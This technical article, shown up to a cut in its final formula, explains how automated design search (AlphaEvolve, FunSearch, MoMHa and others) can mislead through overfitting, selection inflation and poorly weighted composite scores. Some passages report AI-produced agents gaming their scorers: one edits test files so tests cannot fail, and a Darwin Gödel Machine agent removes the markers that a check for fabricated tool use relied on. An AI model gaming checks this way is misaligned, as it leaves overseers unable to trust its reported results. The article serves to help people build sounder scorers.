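# Overfitting and misaligned objectives in automated design search against composite scores

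## How automated design search works and where its score can mislead

In automated design search, a program proposes designs for software or machine-learning systems, scores each one, and bases its next proposals on the best scorers. A large language model now usually writes the proposals, which range from a dozen-line function to a complete agent. Engineers and mathematicians use the method when they can write a program that measures how good a solution is but cannot write the solution itself. It has moved quickly from research into commercial use. Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026.

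A search run ends with a winning design and a score, but the score may be a poor guide to how well the design will work in use. Sometimes the design does well on the test cases used in the search but worse on others. Sometimes the score results from a fault in the scoring code. Sometimes the score is correct for what it measures but omits something the user needs. All three failures can produce a high score and a disappointing product, but they need different fixes, so anyone who runs a search has to be able to tell them apart.

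### One round of the loop

A *candidate* is one design that the search has produced. The *scorer* is whatever turns a candidate into a number, such as a piece of code, a test set or a judging model. Users have to supply the scorer. The cloud version of AlphaEvolve includes the language models, the store of past programs and the software that assembles prompts, but not the scorer, because it depends heavily on the customer's business, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

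*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes one round of the search in six lines of pseudocode. The controlling program draws a parent from the stored candidates, and a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and the user's instructions. A language model replies with an edit, written as passages to find and their replacements. The controlling program applies the edit to the parent, runs the scorer on the resulting child, and stores the child and its results with the other candidates for later rounds.

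The paper's example is an image classifier. The parent is a small network with three residual blocks, and the prompt lists its accuracy (0.862), a score derived from its log loss (0.387), and the mean of the two (0.624). The language model recommends more capacity and more regularisation. It raises the number of blocks to six and replaces the Adam optimiser with a variant that shrinks the weights during training. The scorer then determines whether the new design counts as an improvement.

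Systems differ in how they handle poor candidates. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, in 2023. FunSearch discarded programs that exceeded their time or memory limits or returned an invalid answer, and stored the rest. AlphaEvolve can also put candidates through tests of rising difficulty and drop the weak ones early. In both systems, a stored candidate with a low score seldom becomes a parent for new candidates. This filtering lets the method work with a language model that is often wrong, because bad edits score badly, but it does not protect against a bad scorer.

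### One incumbent or a whole archive

The simplest version is the *(1+1) loop*, a name from evolutionary computation. The search keeps one candidate, generates one new candidate each round, and switches to the new one if it scores higher (many versions also switch on a tie). Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, start their explanation of AlphaEvolve with this kind of local search. Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The search starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if it improves the score, which is the number of edges minus a penalty for each triangle or four-cycle. FunSearch applied the same kind of search to programs that generate graphs, where a single edit can change the whole graph.

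A (1+1) loop gets stuck at any incumbent that no single edit improves. Most current systems therefore keep an *archive*, also called a population, and choose parents from it by chance, with odds that favour high scores. In one of the rules that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe, the search ranks its *n* candidates from best (rank 1) to worst, and the candidate of rank *r* becomes the parent with probability

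*p(r) = r^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + n^(−α))*.

With α = 0, every candidate is equally likely to become the parent. With ten candidates, the best is chosen about 34% of the time when α = 1 and about 65% when α = 2. As α grows without limit, the rule becomes hill-climbing from the current best. Another of their rules multiplies a performance term by 1/(1 + the number of children a candidate already has), so that the search does not keep returning to the same parent. Archives often consist of *islands*, subpopulations that evolve separately. FunSearch periodically emptied the worse half of its islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving island.

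The number of candidates a search scored matters more for interpreting its final score than whether the search kept an incumbent or an archive. Either way, the winner has the highest of many imperfect measurements, and the highest tends to be a lucky one. The amount by which it overstates the design's true quality is called *selection inflation*. In a (1+1) loop that never re-scores its incumbent, one lucky score can also block better challengers for the rest of the run.

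### What people search for

Automated design search began with programs. FunSearch evolved a single function of ten to twenty lines inside a fixed skeleton, optimised one metric, and needed on the order of a million samples from a now long-outdated language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can optimise several metrics at once. ShinkaEvolve, which is open source, beat AlphaEvolve's result on a circle-packing problem with only about 150 candidates.

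Other searches look for agents, which consist of a language model and a *harness*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024) had a language model write new agents as code and collect them in an archive. AFlow (2024) used tree search to find workflows, which are fixed sequences of model calls. Meta-Harness (2026) searches over harness code and gives the model that proposes candidates access to the code, scores and execution logs of earlier ones. Lange and colleagues also applied ShinkaEvolve to harnesses, with a limit of ten model calls per problem. They scored each candidate three times on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The best design used seven calls: three to draft solutions, three to criticise them and one to write the final answer.

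In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), each candidate is a coding agent that writes its next version by editing its own source code. AIRA-dojo (2025) and its successor AIRA2 (2026) search for machine-learning pipelines, which are programs that prepare data, train a model and produce predictions, like those entered in data-science competitions.

### The search score, the held-out test and the goal

A *composite score* is one number computed from several measures, for example by a weighted sum. The average in the image-classifier prompt is a very simple example. The *search score* is the score the loop uses to decide which candidates to keep. A *held-out test* is an evaluation whose results never influence the search. The *goal* is what the user wants the design to do in use, and there may be no numerical measure of it.

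FunSearch's work on bin packing shows all of these except the composite. The task is to pack items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. The search score came from randomly generated instances, each with as many items as those in OR1, the smallest of four standard benchmark sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the winning rule on the benchmarks only after the search had ended. On OR1 it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 5.81% for the usual "best fit" rule. On OR4, whose instances are larger than any in the search, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. These are encouraging results from a proper held-out test. But the goal would be something like using fewer lorries or machines in a real operation, which no benchmark of simulated items measures. Sometimes a direct measurement of the goal exists. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*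 (2025) reports that an evolved scheduling rule, in production for more than a year, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, though this is the company's own figure.

In pure mathematics, a score can measure exactly what researchers want. FunSearch looked for large *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three on a line. Its scorer checked that condition and counted the points. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. If the check is sound, this score can't mislead, because the mathematicians wanted a bigger set and there are no new cases on which the set might do worse. Much of the fame of these systems comes from problems of this kind, but we can't infer much from them about how far to trust the score of an evolved agent or training pipeline, where the test cases are a sample and the metric is a proxy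 for the real goal.

### From the search score to the goal

Write *S* for the winner's search score, *M* for the score it would get from the same scorer on a very large supply of fresh cases, and *G* for its value by the goal, on the same scale. Then

*S − G = (S − M) + (M − G)*.

The difference *S − M* measures *overfitting to the evaluation*, which is how much better the candidate does on the cases used in the search than on fresh cases measured the same way. The difference *M − G* comes from the metric itself. If it were the same for every candidate, it would not affect which one is chosen. If it varies enough to change their order, the search has a *misaligned objective*, a score that ranks designs differently from the goal even when the measurement is perfect.

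In an invented example, a firm searches for an agent that repairs software bugs. The composite score is 0.8 times the share of bugs whose tests pass after the repair, plus 0.2 times the share of attempts that finish within ten minutes. The search uses 100 bugs. The goal is the same sum, except that a bug counts as repaired only if the software's maintainers would accept the repair.

| | Starting agent | Agent A | Agent B |
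|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, 100 search bugs | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Tests pass, fresh bugs | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| Maintainers accept, fresh bugs | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Finished in time, all bugs | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| **Search score (*S*)** | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| **Same metric, fresh bugs (*M*)** | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| **Goal (*G*)** | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The search returns agent A, which scores 0.27 higher than the starting agent. On fresh bugs the gain is 0.19, and measured against the goal it is 0.07. A's search score exceeds its real value by 0.20. Overfitting accounts for 0.08 of this, partly from selection inflation and partly from edits that happen to suit those hundred bugs. The other 0.12 comes from the difference between the metric and the goal. Overfitting did not affect the choice between A and B, because it inflated both scores by 0.08. The metric did, causing the search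 to rank B second even though B is the better agent.

Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target. A design search deliberately selects for a high score hundreds or thousands of times in a run, so it favours designs whose scores overstate the quality they were meant to measure.

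How much real searches overfit depends a good deal on the task. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 30 runs of four search frameworks on programming-contest problems. The searches saw only the public test cases. The researchers then re-scored each successive best program on the private cases that the contest organiser uses for judging. In 9 of the 30 runs, the public score rose but the private rating ended below that of the starting program. Both rose in another 9, and the private rating did not change in the remaining 12. (The paper's text counts two frameworks that overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but its tallies give three.) Some of the falls are too small to prove anything, including one of a single rating point, but others are large. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's best program lost 1,610 rating points, while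 that of another framework, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. The count also leaves out milder overfitting, since a program that gained a lot on the public cases and a little on the private ones counts as a success.

### Where scorer exploits belong

A *scorer exploit* is a high score obtained through a fault in the scorer, without doing the task. The coded metric differs from the intended one. In the example, maintainers reject repairs for 15 of every 100 fresh bugs on which agent A passes the tests. Suppose that in 5 of these the agent edited the test file so that the test could not fail, and in the other 10 it wrote a real repair that broke a feature no test covers. With the weight of 0.8, the gap of 0.12 splits into 0.04 from scorer exploits and 0.08 from what the metric leaves out. The firm can close the smaller part by making the test files read-only. To close the rest, it has to decide what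 else it wants from a repair and find a way to measure it.

Georgiev and colleagues saw exploits often enough across their 67 mathematical problems to describe a "cheating phenomenon". One source was a scorer that checked a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only a finite number of points, so a function could pass and still dip below zero between them. Another was a scorer that relied on the answers of cheap, unreliable language models. Agents have more ways to exploit a scorer than mathematical constructions do, and one Darwin Gödel Machine run produced an agent that beat a check for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the check relied on. The fix can be simple. When Novikov and colleagues searched for ways to multiply matrices, their scorer rounded every entry of a proposed solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so that numerical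 error could not let a nearly correct solution pass.

The same mathematicians report a milder problem, in which the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions that scored well under the rules as written but were of no interest to anyone. The cause was a misaligned objective rather than a bug, so correct code would not fix it.

### Why the distinction matters in practice

The standard response to a doubtful score is to collect more test cases, which does reduce overfitting. If an agent's true pass rate is 70%, its measured rate on 100 random bugs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. On 10,000 bugs, the standard error is under half a point. Edits that suit only a few particular bugs also raise the score much less when the test set has 10,000 bugs.

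None of this brings the metric closer to the goal. Maintainers would reject the same share of agent A's repairs however many bugs the firm collected. More data can even make the outcome worse. A's true pass rate on the tests is 70% and B's is 65%. If the two agents succeed and fail independently, a comparison on a fresh sample of 100 bugs would reverse that order by chance about one time in five, and the firm would then choose B, which is the better agent despite its lower pass rate. With 10,000 bugs, the firm would wrongly choose A almost every time.

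So it helps to find out which gap one has before spending money on it. Running the unchanged scorer on fresh cases gives an estimate of *M*, and if the score drops sharply, the search has overfitted. A stable score is evidence against overfitting but not against a faulty scorer, which will usually be just as faulty on fresh cases. To learn about *G*, someone has to judge a sample of the winner's outputs by the goal and read its code for signs that it earned its score by some means other than doing the task.

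Developing the scorer is slow and usually takes more than one version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve in their own fields, describes many months of work in which the experts discovered constraints they had not known to write down, often because early results revealed the omission.

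## Combining several measures into one score

An automated search has to choose the better of two candidates hundreds of times without human input. If the user cares about accuracy, cost and safety together, someone must decide beforehand how much of one to give up for another. Whoever writes the rule for combining the measures makes that decision, even if they don't think of it that way.

### Weights are exchange rates

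The most common rule is a *weighted sum*. Take an invented search for a customer-service agent, with three measures that each run from 0 to 1:

*score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.2 × economy + 0.1 × safety*.

Economy falls as the agent uses more tokens, the word fragments that model providers bill for. Safety is the share of test requests to which the agent responds safely. The weights determine how much of a gain in one measure offsets a loss in another. One percentage point of accuracy adds 0.007 to the score, the same as 3.5 points of economy or 7 points of safety.

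Suppose a variant raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.64, lowers safety from 0.95 to 0.70 and leaves economy unchanged. The accuracy gain adds 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 to the score and the safety loss subtracts 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The score rises by 0.003, so the search keeps the variant, even though unsafe responses have risen from 5 to 30 in 100 and correct answers only from 60 to 64. Later rounds build on this variant and can trade safety for accuracy again. With these weights, a gain of 13.6 points in accuracy would offset the loss of all the safety the agent started with. A measure left out of the score has a weight of zero, so the search can reduce it by any amount without lowering the score.

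The same arithmetic applies to a real dispatch problem at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, which Ceyhan (2026) used in *ParetoChat* to test a language-model interface that turns requests into optimiser settings. A user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. The model gave that delay a weight of 0.8 and gave 0.1 each to pickup duration and pickup delay, and the optimiser returned a plan with 288 minutes of delivery delay and 633 minutes of pickup duration. When the user asked again, the weights and the plan stayed the same. On the third request, the model raised the weight on delivery delay to 0.9, and the delay fell to 285 minutes while pickup duration rose to 668. If the weights apply to raw minutes, as the results suggest, one minute of delivery delay at first counted as much as eight minutes of pickup duration and later as much as eighteen. Cutting three minutes of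 delay therefore justified adding 35 minutes of pickup duration only under the second set of weights. The user had wanted to minimise delivery delay regardless of the other measures, but the model set up the optimiser to do that only when the user named the method.

### Rescaling a measure changes its price

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the measure it applies to. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and economy, defined as 1 − tokens/10,000, has a weight of 0.2, saving 1,000 tokens adds 0.02 to the score, as much as 2.9 points of accuracy. If economy is instead defined as 1 − tokens/50,000, the same saving is worth only 0.6 points of accuracy, even though the weights are unchanged.

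*Min-max scaling* makes this worse when the search takes the ends of the scale from its own candidates. It replaces each value *x* by (*x* − min)/(max − min), so that the worst stored candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose accuracy in the archive runs from 0.40 to 0.80 and safety from 0.70 to 0.95. The variant's gain in accuracy becomes 0.04/0.40 = 0.10, which adds 0.07 to its score after weighting. Its loss of safety becomes 0.25/0.25 = 1, which subtracts 0.10, so the variant scores below its parent. Then the search produces a third agent with a safety of 0.20. The safety range is now 0.75 wide, so the variant's loss subtracts only 0.033, and the variant scores 0.037 above its parent even though neither agent has changed. Fixing both ends of every scale before the run avoids this, for instance at the starting design's value and at a level that would fully satisfy the user.

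### Geometric means

A *weighted geometric mean* raises each measure to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, here accuracy^0.7 × economy^0.2 × safety^0.1. It gives no protection against lopsided designs in the example, though people often recommend it for that purpose because a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. The variant's score is (0.64/0.60)^0.7 × (0.70/0.95)^0.1 ≈ 1.015 times its parent's, so the search keeps it again. With the same gain in accuracy, safety could fall to about 0.60 before the search rejected the variant, compared with 0.67 under the sum.

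A geometric mean responds to percentage changes in each measure. When accuracy is 0.60 and safety 0.95, a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a loss of about 11 points of safety, compared with 7 under the weighted sum. If safety were only 0.10, the same gain would offset a loss of 1.2 points. The geometric mean therefore protects a measure strongly only when it is already close to zero.

When measures are combined by a geometric mean, changing the units of one multiplies every candidate's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Moving a measure's zero, however, changes how much an improvement counts. A rise in the safe share from 0.98 to 0.99 barely changes the score, but the same improvement expressed as an unsafe share halves the measure, from 0.02 to 0.01. In a geometric mean of speeds over test sizes, doubling the speed on the smallest size also counts as much as doubling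 it on the largest, where most of the running time may go.

### Gates, priorities and targets

A *gate* is a requirement that a candidate must pass whatever its other scores. With a gate at safety 0.90, the search discards the variant however accurate it is. Optimisation researchers call this the constraint method, which maximises one objective and sets minimum levels for the rest. It suits any measure for which the user can name an unacceptable level more easily than they can say how much of it they would trade for a gain in another.

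Above the gate, though, extra safety does not raise the score. A search will replace a design that scores 0.95 on safety with one that scores 0.90 if accuracy rises by a tenth of a point. Ceyhan's version of the method adds small positive terms for the constrained measures, which break ties in favour of the better design but would not prevent this trade. If safety above the gate matters, it also needs a substantial weight in the score. Measurement error can also let designs pass when their true safety is below the gate. With 50 safety tests, an agent whose true rate is 0.85 will pass a gate at 0.90 about 22% of the time, so a search that tries many such agents will let some through.

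*Ordered priorities*, also known as lexicographic order, rank candidates by the most important measure and use the next one only to break ties. Any improvement in the first measure, however small, outweighs any loss in the others. The dispatch user was asking for this. It works badly on noisy scores, because exact ties are rare and a lucky difference of one test case can override all the other measures. The usual fix is to treat differences below some tolerance as ties.

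The *reference-point* method sets a target for each measure and scores a candidate by its largest weighted shortfall, or by its smallest weighted surplus if it meets every target. This rewards improving whichever measure falls furthest short of its target. Business users may find targets such as "at least 80% accuracy at under 2,000 tokens" easier to state than weights.

### Designs that no weights can select

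Suppose three designs score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two measures. Neither of the other designs beats the second on both measures, and a user who needs some of each would choose it. But a weighted sum with weights *w* and 1 − *w* gives the designs scores of *w*, 0.4 and 1 − *w*. Since at least one of *w* and 1 − *w* is always 0.5 or more, the weighted sum always picks the first or the third design.

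A candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of candidates that nothing dominates, and all three designs are on it. If every weight is positive, the design with the highest weighted sum is always on the front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that each design on the front can be found with some set of weights if the set of achievable scores has a suitably convex shape. Otherwise, some parts of the front may be impossible to find with any weights. If the whole front curves toward worse scores, a weighted sum finds only the extremes, so *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls weighted sums problematic when the front's shape isn't known beforehand. The shape is nearly always unknown in searches over code and agents.

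The table shows what each rule does with the two examples.

| Rule | Variant with more accuracy and less safety | Choice among (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Keeps it | An extreme, whatever the weights |
| Geometric mean | Keeps it | The middle |
| Gate | Rejects it (safety at least 0.90) | The middle (second measure at least 0.3) |
| Ordered priorities | Keeps it if accuracy comes first | An extreme |
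| Pareto front | Keeps it alongside its parent | All three |

### Pareto search and hypervolume

A Pareto search keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates and draws its parents from that set. Nobody has to weight the measures against each other during the run, and a design that is mediocre overall but excellent on one measure can still be a parent.

In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a trip-planning agent seven times for each request, with revised instructions after the first run. They measured how well the plan met the request, how soundly the agent used its tools, and how far untrusted text had influenced it. The archived plans varied widely. With the Gemma model, picking the best plan for each request gave an average task score of 0.871 and a risk of 0.247, while picking the safest plan gave a task score of 0.650 and a risk of 0.063. The agent had a task score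 of 0.748 without any search, so the safest plans were clearly less useful than those it produced without searching.

Someone still has to choose among these. Jiang and colleagues discarded any attempt that was worse than the first on task or safety, then ranked the rest first by tool use, then by safety, then by task score. This gave a task score of 0.844 at a risk of 0.208. A search guided by an equal-weight sum, with the same final rule, reached 0.792 at a risk of 0.207. The comparison favours keeping the front during the search, but they tested only one set of weights and say they have not shown an advantage over all other weightings.

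The user now chooses how to trade the measures against each other at the end of the run, when they can at least see the available options. The search still doesn't account for measures that nobody included, so if the three measures omit whether travellers like the trips, the front can lack every plan they would have liked. But adding many measures leaves the search with little reason to discard any candidate, because almost every one is best at something.

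To compare whole fronts, researchers often use the *hypervolume*. They first choose a *reference point* that is worse than any acceptable design. Each design covers the box between that point and its own scores. The hypervolume is the total volume of these boxes, counting overlaps once, so a dominated design adds nothing. With two measures and a reference point of (0, 0), the design (0.8, 0.3) covers 0.24 and the design (0.5, 0.6) adds 0.15, for a hypervolume of 0.39.

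Hypervolume needs no weights, but the choice of reference point, like a choice of weights, affects how much each design counts. In the three-design example with the reference at (0, 0), the boxes of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no area, so the middle design supplies the whole hypervolume of 0.16. If the reference moves to (−0.5, −0.5), each extreme adds 0.30 that no other design covers, while the middle still adds 0.16.

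### MoMHa: accuracy, safety and tokens

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) applies several of these rules to one search and reports enough numbers to show their effects. As in Meta-Harness, a coding agent writes each new harness after studying the earlier ones. The search keeps a new harness only if it improves a weighted sum, *R*, in which one point of accuracy counts as much as one point of safety or a saving of 1,000 tokens. An appendix also gives the setting in another script, where 1,000 tokens count as much as ten points of accuracy. The search ranks harnesses by this sum because a conventional Pareto search would need too many expensive evaluations, but the agent sees the three measures separately.

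For the final comparison they use a different composite:

*J = 6 × accuracy × safety / ln(tokens)*.

The main text omits the factor of 6, but it appears in an appendix and is needed to reproduce the published values. Accuracy and tokens are measured on the task in question. Each system has a single safety score, which is its average on three sets of requests that are harmful for some users and harmless for others.

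*R* and *J* both reward the same three things, accuracy, safety and low token use, but they trade them off at very different rates. If a harness with 54% accuracy goes from using 500 tokens to 2,000, its accuracy must rise by 1.5 points to keep the same *R*, but by 12 points to keep the same *J*. A design that wins on one score can therefore easily lose on the other.

The search ran with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 examples per task, with another 50 held out for testing. A language model wrote all the examples for the seven skill tasks. Mukherjee and Tanjim then tested the harnesses on twelve models. The ten baselines include plain step-by-step prompting, a random mix of strategies, six prompt optimisers, and Meta-Harness, which optimises accuracy alone. Over the seven skill tasks and the three safety sets, MoMHa averaged a *J* of 0.482, against 0.198 to 0.422 for the baselines. On seven public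 benchmarks that were not used in the search, it averaged 0.461, against 0.377 for the best baseline, the prompt optimiser DSPy. Without the programming benchmark MBPP, that lead shrinks from 0.084 to about 0.05.

The composite score *J* can hide which system does better at a task. On multiple-choice questions, Meta-Harness answered 69.8% correctly with 359 tokens per question, while MoMHa answered 57.8% correctly with 783. MoMHa still has the higher *J*, by 0.408 to 0.407, because each task score is multiplied by the system's safety average, which is 0.781 for MoMHa and 0.569 for Meta-Harness. Mukherjee and Tanjim acknowledge that this multiplier rewards the safer system even on tasks unrelated to safety. The comparison is also uneven because the "Meta-Harness" used on the safety sets is a hand-written harness that no search had improved.

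The hypervolume scores show the same pattern, with 0.481 for MoMHa, 0.362 for Meta-Harness and 0.406 for the best baseline. They combine accuracy, safety and token efficiency. Efficiency falls to zero at 1,632 tokens, the 95th percentile of all measurements in the study, so the cutoff depends on which systems were compared. Each system's "front" consists of twelve points, one for each language model, so the hypervolume describes how one method performs across models rather than a range of harnesses a user could choose from.

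To test whether the choice of *J* had produced the win, they ranked fourteen systems, including variants of MoMHa, by eight rules: *J* itself, four weighted sums, a product without tokens, a version with safety measured per task, and a count of Pareto dominance. MoMHa came first on the synthetic tasks under every rule. On the public benchmarks it came first under three rules, second under the four weighted sums and third under the dominance count. This is good evidence that the formula did not create the result. But the rules use no measures other than accuracy, safety and tokens, so the rankings don't show how MoMHa would compare on a fourth.

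The explanations for individual results are less secure. MoMHa does worse than Meta-Harness at finding names in text, with 56.2% accuracy against 68.6%. Mukherjee and Tanjim call this a deliberate trade of accuracy for lower token use, since a variant without the token penalty scores 69.1%. But MoMHa uses more tokens than Meta-Harness on this task, 633 against 408. Another variant, which kept the token penalty and lost only its safety instructions, reached 66.5%. Chance differences between searches on 50 examples seem at least as likely a cause. The *J* reported for this task is also 0.49, while the accuracy and token figures give about 0.41. With that correction, another system would score highest on the task, and MoMHa's average would be about 0.47, close to the 0.472 in an appendix.

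### What an average hides about single cases

An accuracy score is itself a composite, an equal-weight sum over test cases. *GRAFT* (Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that play the Game of 24, in which a player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Both agents score 50%, but they fail in different ways. One usefully checks that the answer equals 24, but the check accepts 6 × 4 for the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, even though that answer leaves out 1 and 3. A language model that sees only the code and the two scores has no indication that this is the problem. If it also sees the failed answers, it can add a check that each number appears once.

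GRAFT uses an evolutionary search that keeps five agents. Their average scores on 128 validation cases determine which agents become parents and which survive. A language model combines two parents into a new agent. Its prompt includes up to three successful and six failed runs from each parent, but not the correct answers. These runs were already produced during scoring, so including them requires no further evaluations.

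Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with the same search without the sample runs. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in eleven languages, test accuracy rose from 56.7% to 91.6%. On ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, it rose from 56.7% to 58.0%, a difference of two or three of the 200 test puzzles.

The contrast between MGSM and ARC probably comes from how the agents failed on each. The hand-written agents that started the search scored at most 12.5% on MGSM, apparently largely because they returned answers in a format the scorer did not accept. A repeated error message makes that problem easy to diagnose, and one line of code can fix it. The failures on ARC had no such common cause. AFlow reached 92.0% on MGSM without GRAFT's method, so sample runs are not the only way to find the fix.

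One such repair appears in a case study on CRUXEval-I, where the agent must find an input that makes a program return a given output. The starting agents often packed all the inputs into a single object, which made the program crash. Successive agents first counted the inputs, then banned the packed form, then unpacked it automatically, and validation accuracy rose from 43.8% to 68.8%. There was no matching run without the samples, so their share of the gain is unknown.

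GRAFT's main result is an average of 82.0% across six benchmarks, against 72.2% for the best rival. Like any composite, this average should be broken down by benchmark. Most of the lead comes from one benchmark of hard calculations, on which GRAFT scored 96.5% and that rival 53.8%. On the other five, GRAFT's average lead is 3.3 points.

The easiest lesson to apply when running a search is to store the result of every case along with the average. A selection rule can also use these per-case results. GEPA, one of the prompt optimisers in the MoMHa comparison, keeps a Pareto front over individual cases, so it can retain a prompt that solves a case the others cannot.

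### Checks before the search starts

Each exchange rate should be written as a sentence about real events. For the customer-service agent, one would be "We will accept seven more unsafe responses in every hundred requests for one more correct answer." The person accountable for those responses should see that sentence. If they object, accepting fewer unsafe responses for each additional correct answer may solve the problem, or they may have a minimum level of safety in mind and need a gate. It also helps to show them a few pairs of imaginary designs, ask which they prefer, and check whether the score ranks them the same way. A language model can help draft the formula, but the dispatch example is a reason to show users the weights in its draft and let them make corrections.

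The other check is to score some deliberately bad designs, such as an agent that immediately returns an empty answer, one that refuses every request, and one that gives the same answer to everything. In the invented search, an agent that returns nothing has an accuracy of 0 but perfect economy and safety, so it scores 0.30. A clumsy but working agent with an accuracy of 0.30, economy of 0.10 and safety of 0.60 scores 0.29. If the task is hard and the first candidates are weak, the search could settle on an agent that returns nothing.

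MoMHa's safety measure handles refusal fairly well. It gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, so an agent that refuses everything gets 0.5. Meta-Harness's 0.569 is only slightly above that. *J*, by contrast, can give a poor agent a high score. An agent that guesses among four options, with an accuracy of 0.25, a safety of 0.5 and only two tokens, would get 6 × 0.25 × 0.5 / ln 2 ≈ 1.08, higher than any *J* in the paper. At one token the formula divides by zero. No search exploited this, because the loop optimised *R*, but *J* would need a minimum token count before being used as a search score.

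## How much selection alone inflates the winning score

Even a carefully written score overstates the winner, because the search picks the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose an agent would succeed on 60% of an endless supply of tasks, and the scorer tests it on 400 of them. Its measured rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.45 percentage points, and is about as likely to be too low as too high. If the search scores 100 agents that are all exactly this good, with independent errors, the highest score will be about 66.1% on average. The agent with that score is no better than the other 99, so all 6.1 points are selection inflation.

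### Why the best score is too high on average

Let candidate *i* have true quality *μᵢ* and measured score *Vᵢ* = *μᵢ* + *eᵢ*, where the error *eᵢ* averages zero. Let *μ*\* be the true quality of the best candidate. The winning score is at least as high as that candidate's score, which averages *μ*\*, so the winning score averages at least *μ*\*. The winner's true quality is at most *μ*\*. The winning score is therefore higher on average than the winner's true quality, unless the truly best candidate always wins, even though each measurement is unbiased.

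Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which dealt with choices among alternatives ranked by estimates such as net present value.

If *k* candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation *σ*, the average inflation is *m·σ*, where *m* is the average of the highest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, *m* is 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24. With *σ* at 2.45 points, the winner scores 3.8, 6.1 and 7.9 points too high on average. The number of candidates matters less than the number of tasks. Testing ten times as many candidates adds about two points here, while cutting the tasks from 400 to 100 doubles the inflation. The MoMHa search used 50 examples per task. At a 60% success rate, that gives a standard error of 6.9 points, and the best of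 ten equally good harnesses would score almost 11 points too high on average.

Inflation shrinks when the candidates' true values differ, because luck then changes the winner less often. In Smith and Winkler's example with three alternatives, the inflation is 0.85*σ* when the true values are equal. Their *Correction to* the original paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54*σ* when neighbouring true values are one *σ* apart and 0.21*σ* when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22*σ* and 0.05*σ* because of a simulation error. At a distance of one *σ*, the best alternative wins 73% of the time, so the winning score is noticeably too high even though the choice is usually right.

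### Related candidates share their luck

Assuming independent errors overstates the inflation for most searches. Two candidates that differ by one edit will pass and fail mostly the same tasks. If the 400 tasks happen to be easy, both scores rise together and the ranking stays the same, so only luck that differs between candidates affects which one wins.

Two independent agents with a 60% success rate get the same result on 52% of tasks (0.6² + 0.4²) and different results on 48%. Suppose the agents in the search get different results on only 10%. The luck that separates their scores then shrinks by a factor of √(0.10/0.48), or 0.46, and selection inflates the best of 100 scores by 2.8 points instead of 6.1. The winner's score still contains the luck that all the agents share, which has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points here. This shared luck can raise or lower the score, doesn't grow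 with the number of candidates, and largely cancels when the winner is compared with the starting design on the same tasks.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this agreement for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. By the arithmetic above, that would cut selection inflation to a little under two thirds of the independent figure. Those classifiers came from many research groups, but the team also found high agreement among models from two automated searches, one over training settings and one over network architectures. These searches are closer to design search.

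Candidates with similar code can still get different results. An agent built on a language model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so even two identical copies will disagree on some tasks. Archives and islands are meant to keep candidates different, which also lowers agreement. It is better to count the disagreements than to assume there are few. Running every task several times and averaging the results reduces the luck that varies between runs, but a design that happens to suit these 400 tasks will keep its advantage no matter how often they are repeated.

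### Shrinking the winner's lead

When candidates differ in quality, a high score is partly luck and partly evidence of a good design. Suppose true quality varies across candidates with standard deviation *τ* and measurement noise has standard deviation *σ*. Then

*expected true lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)*,

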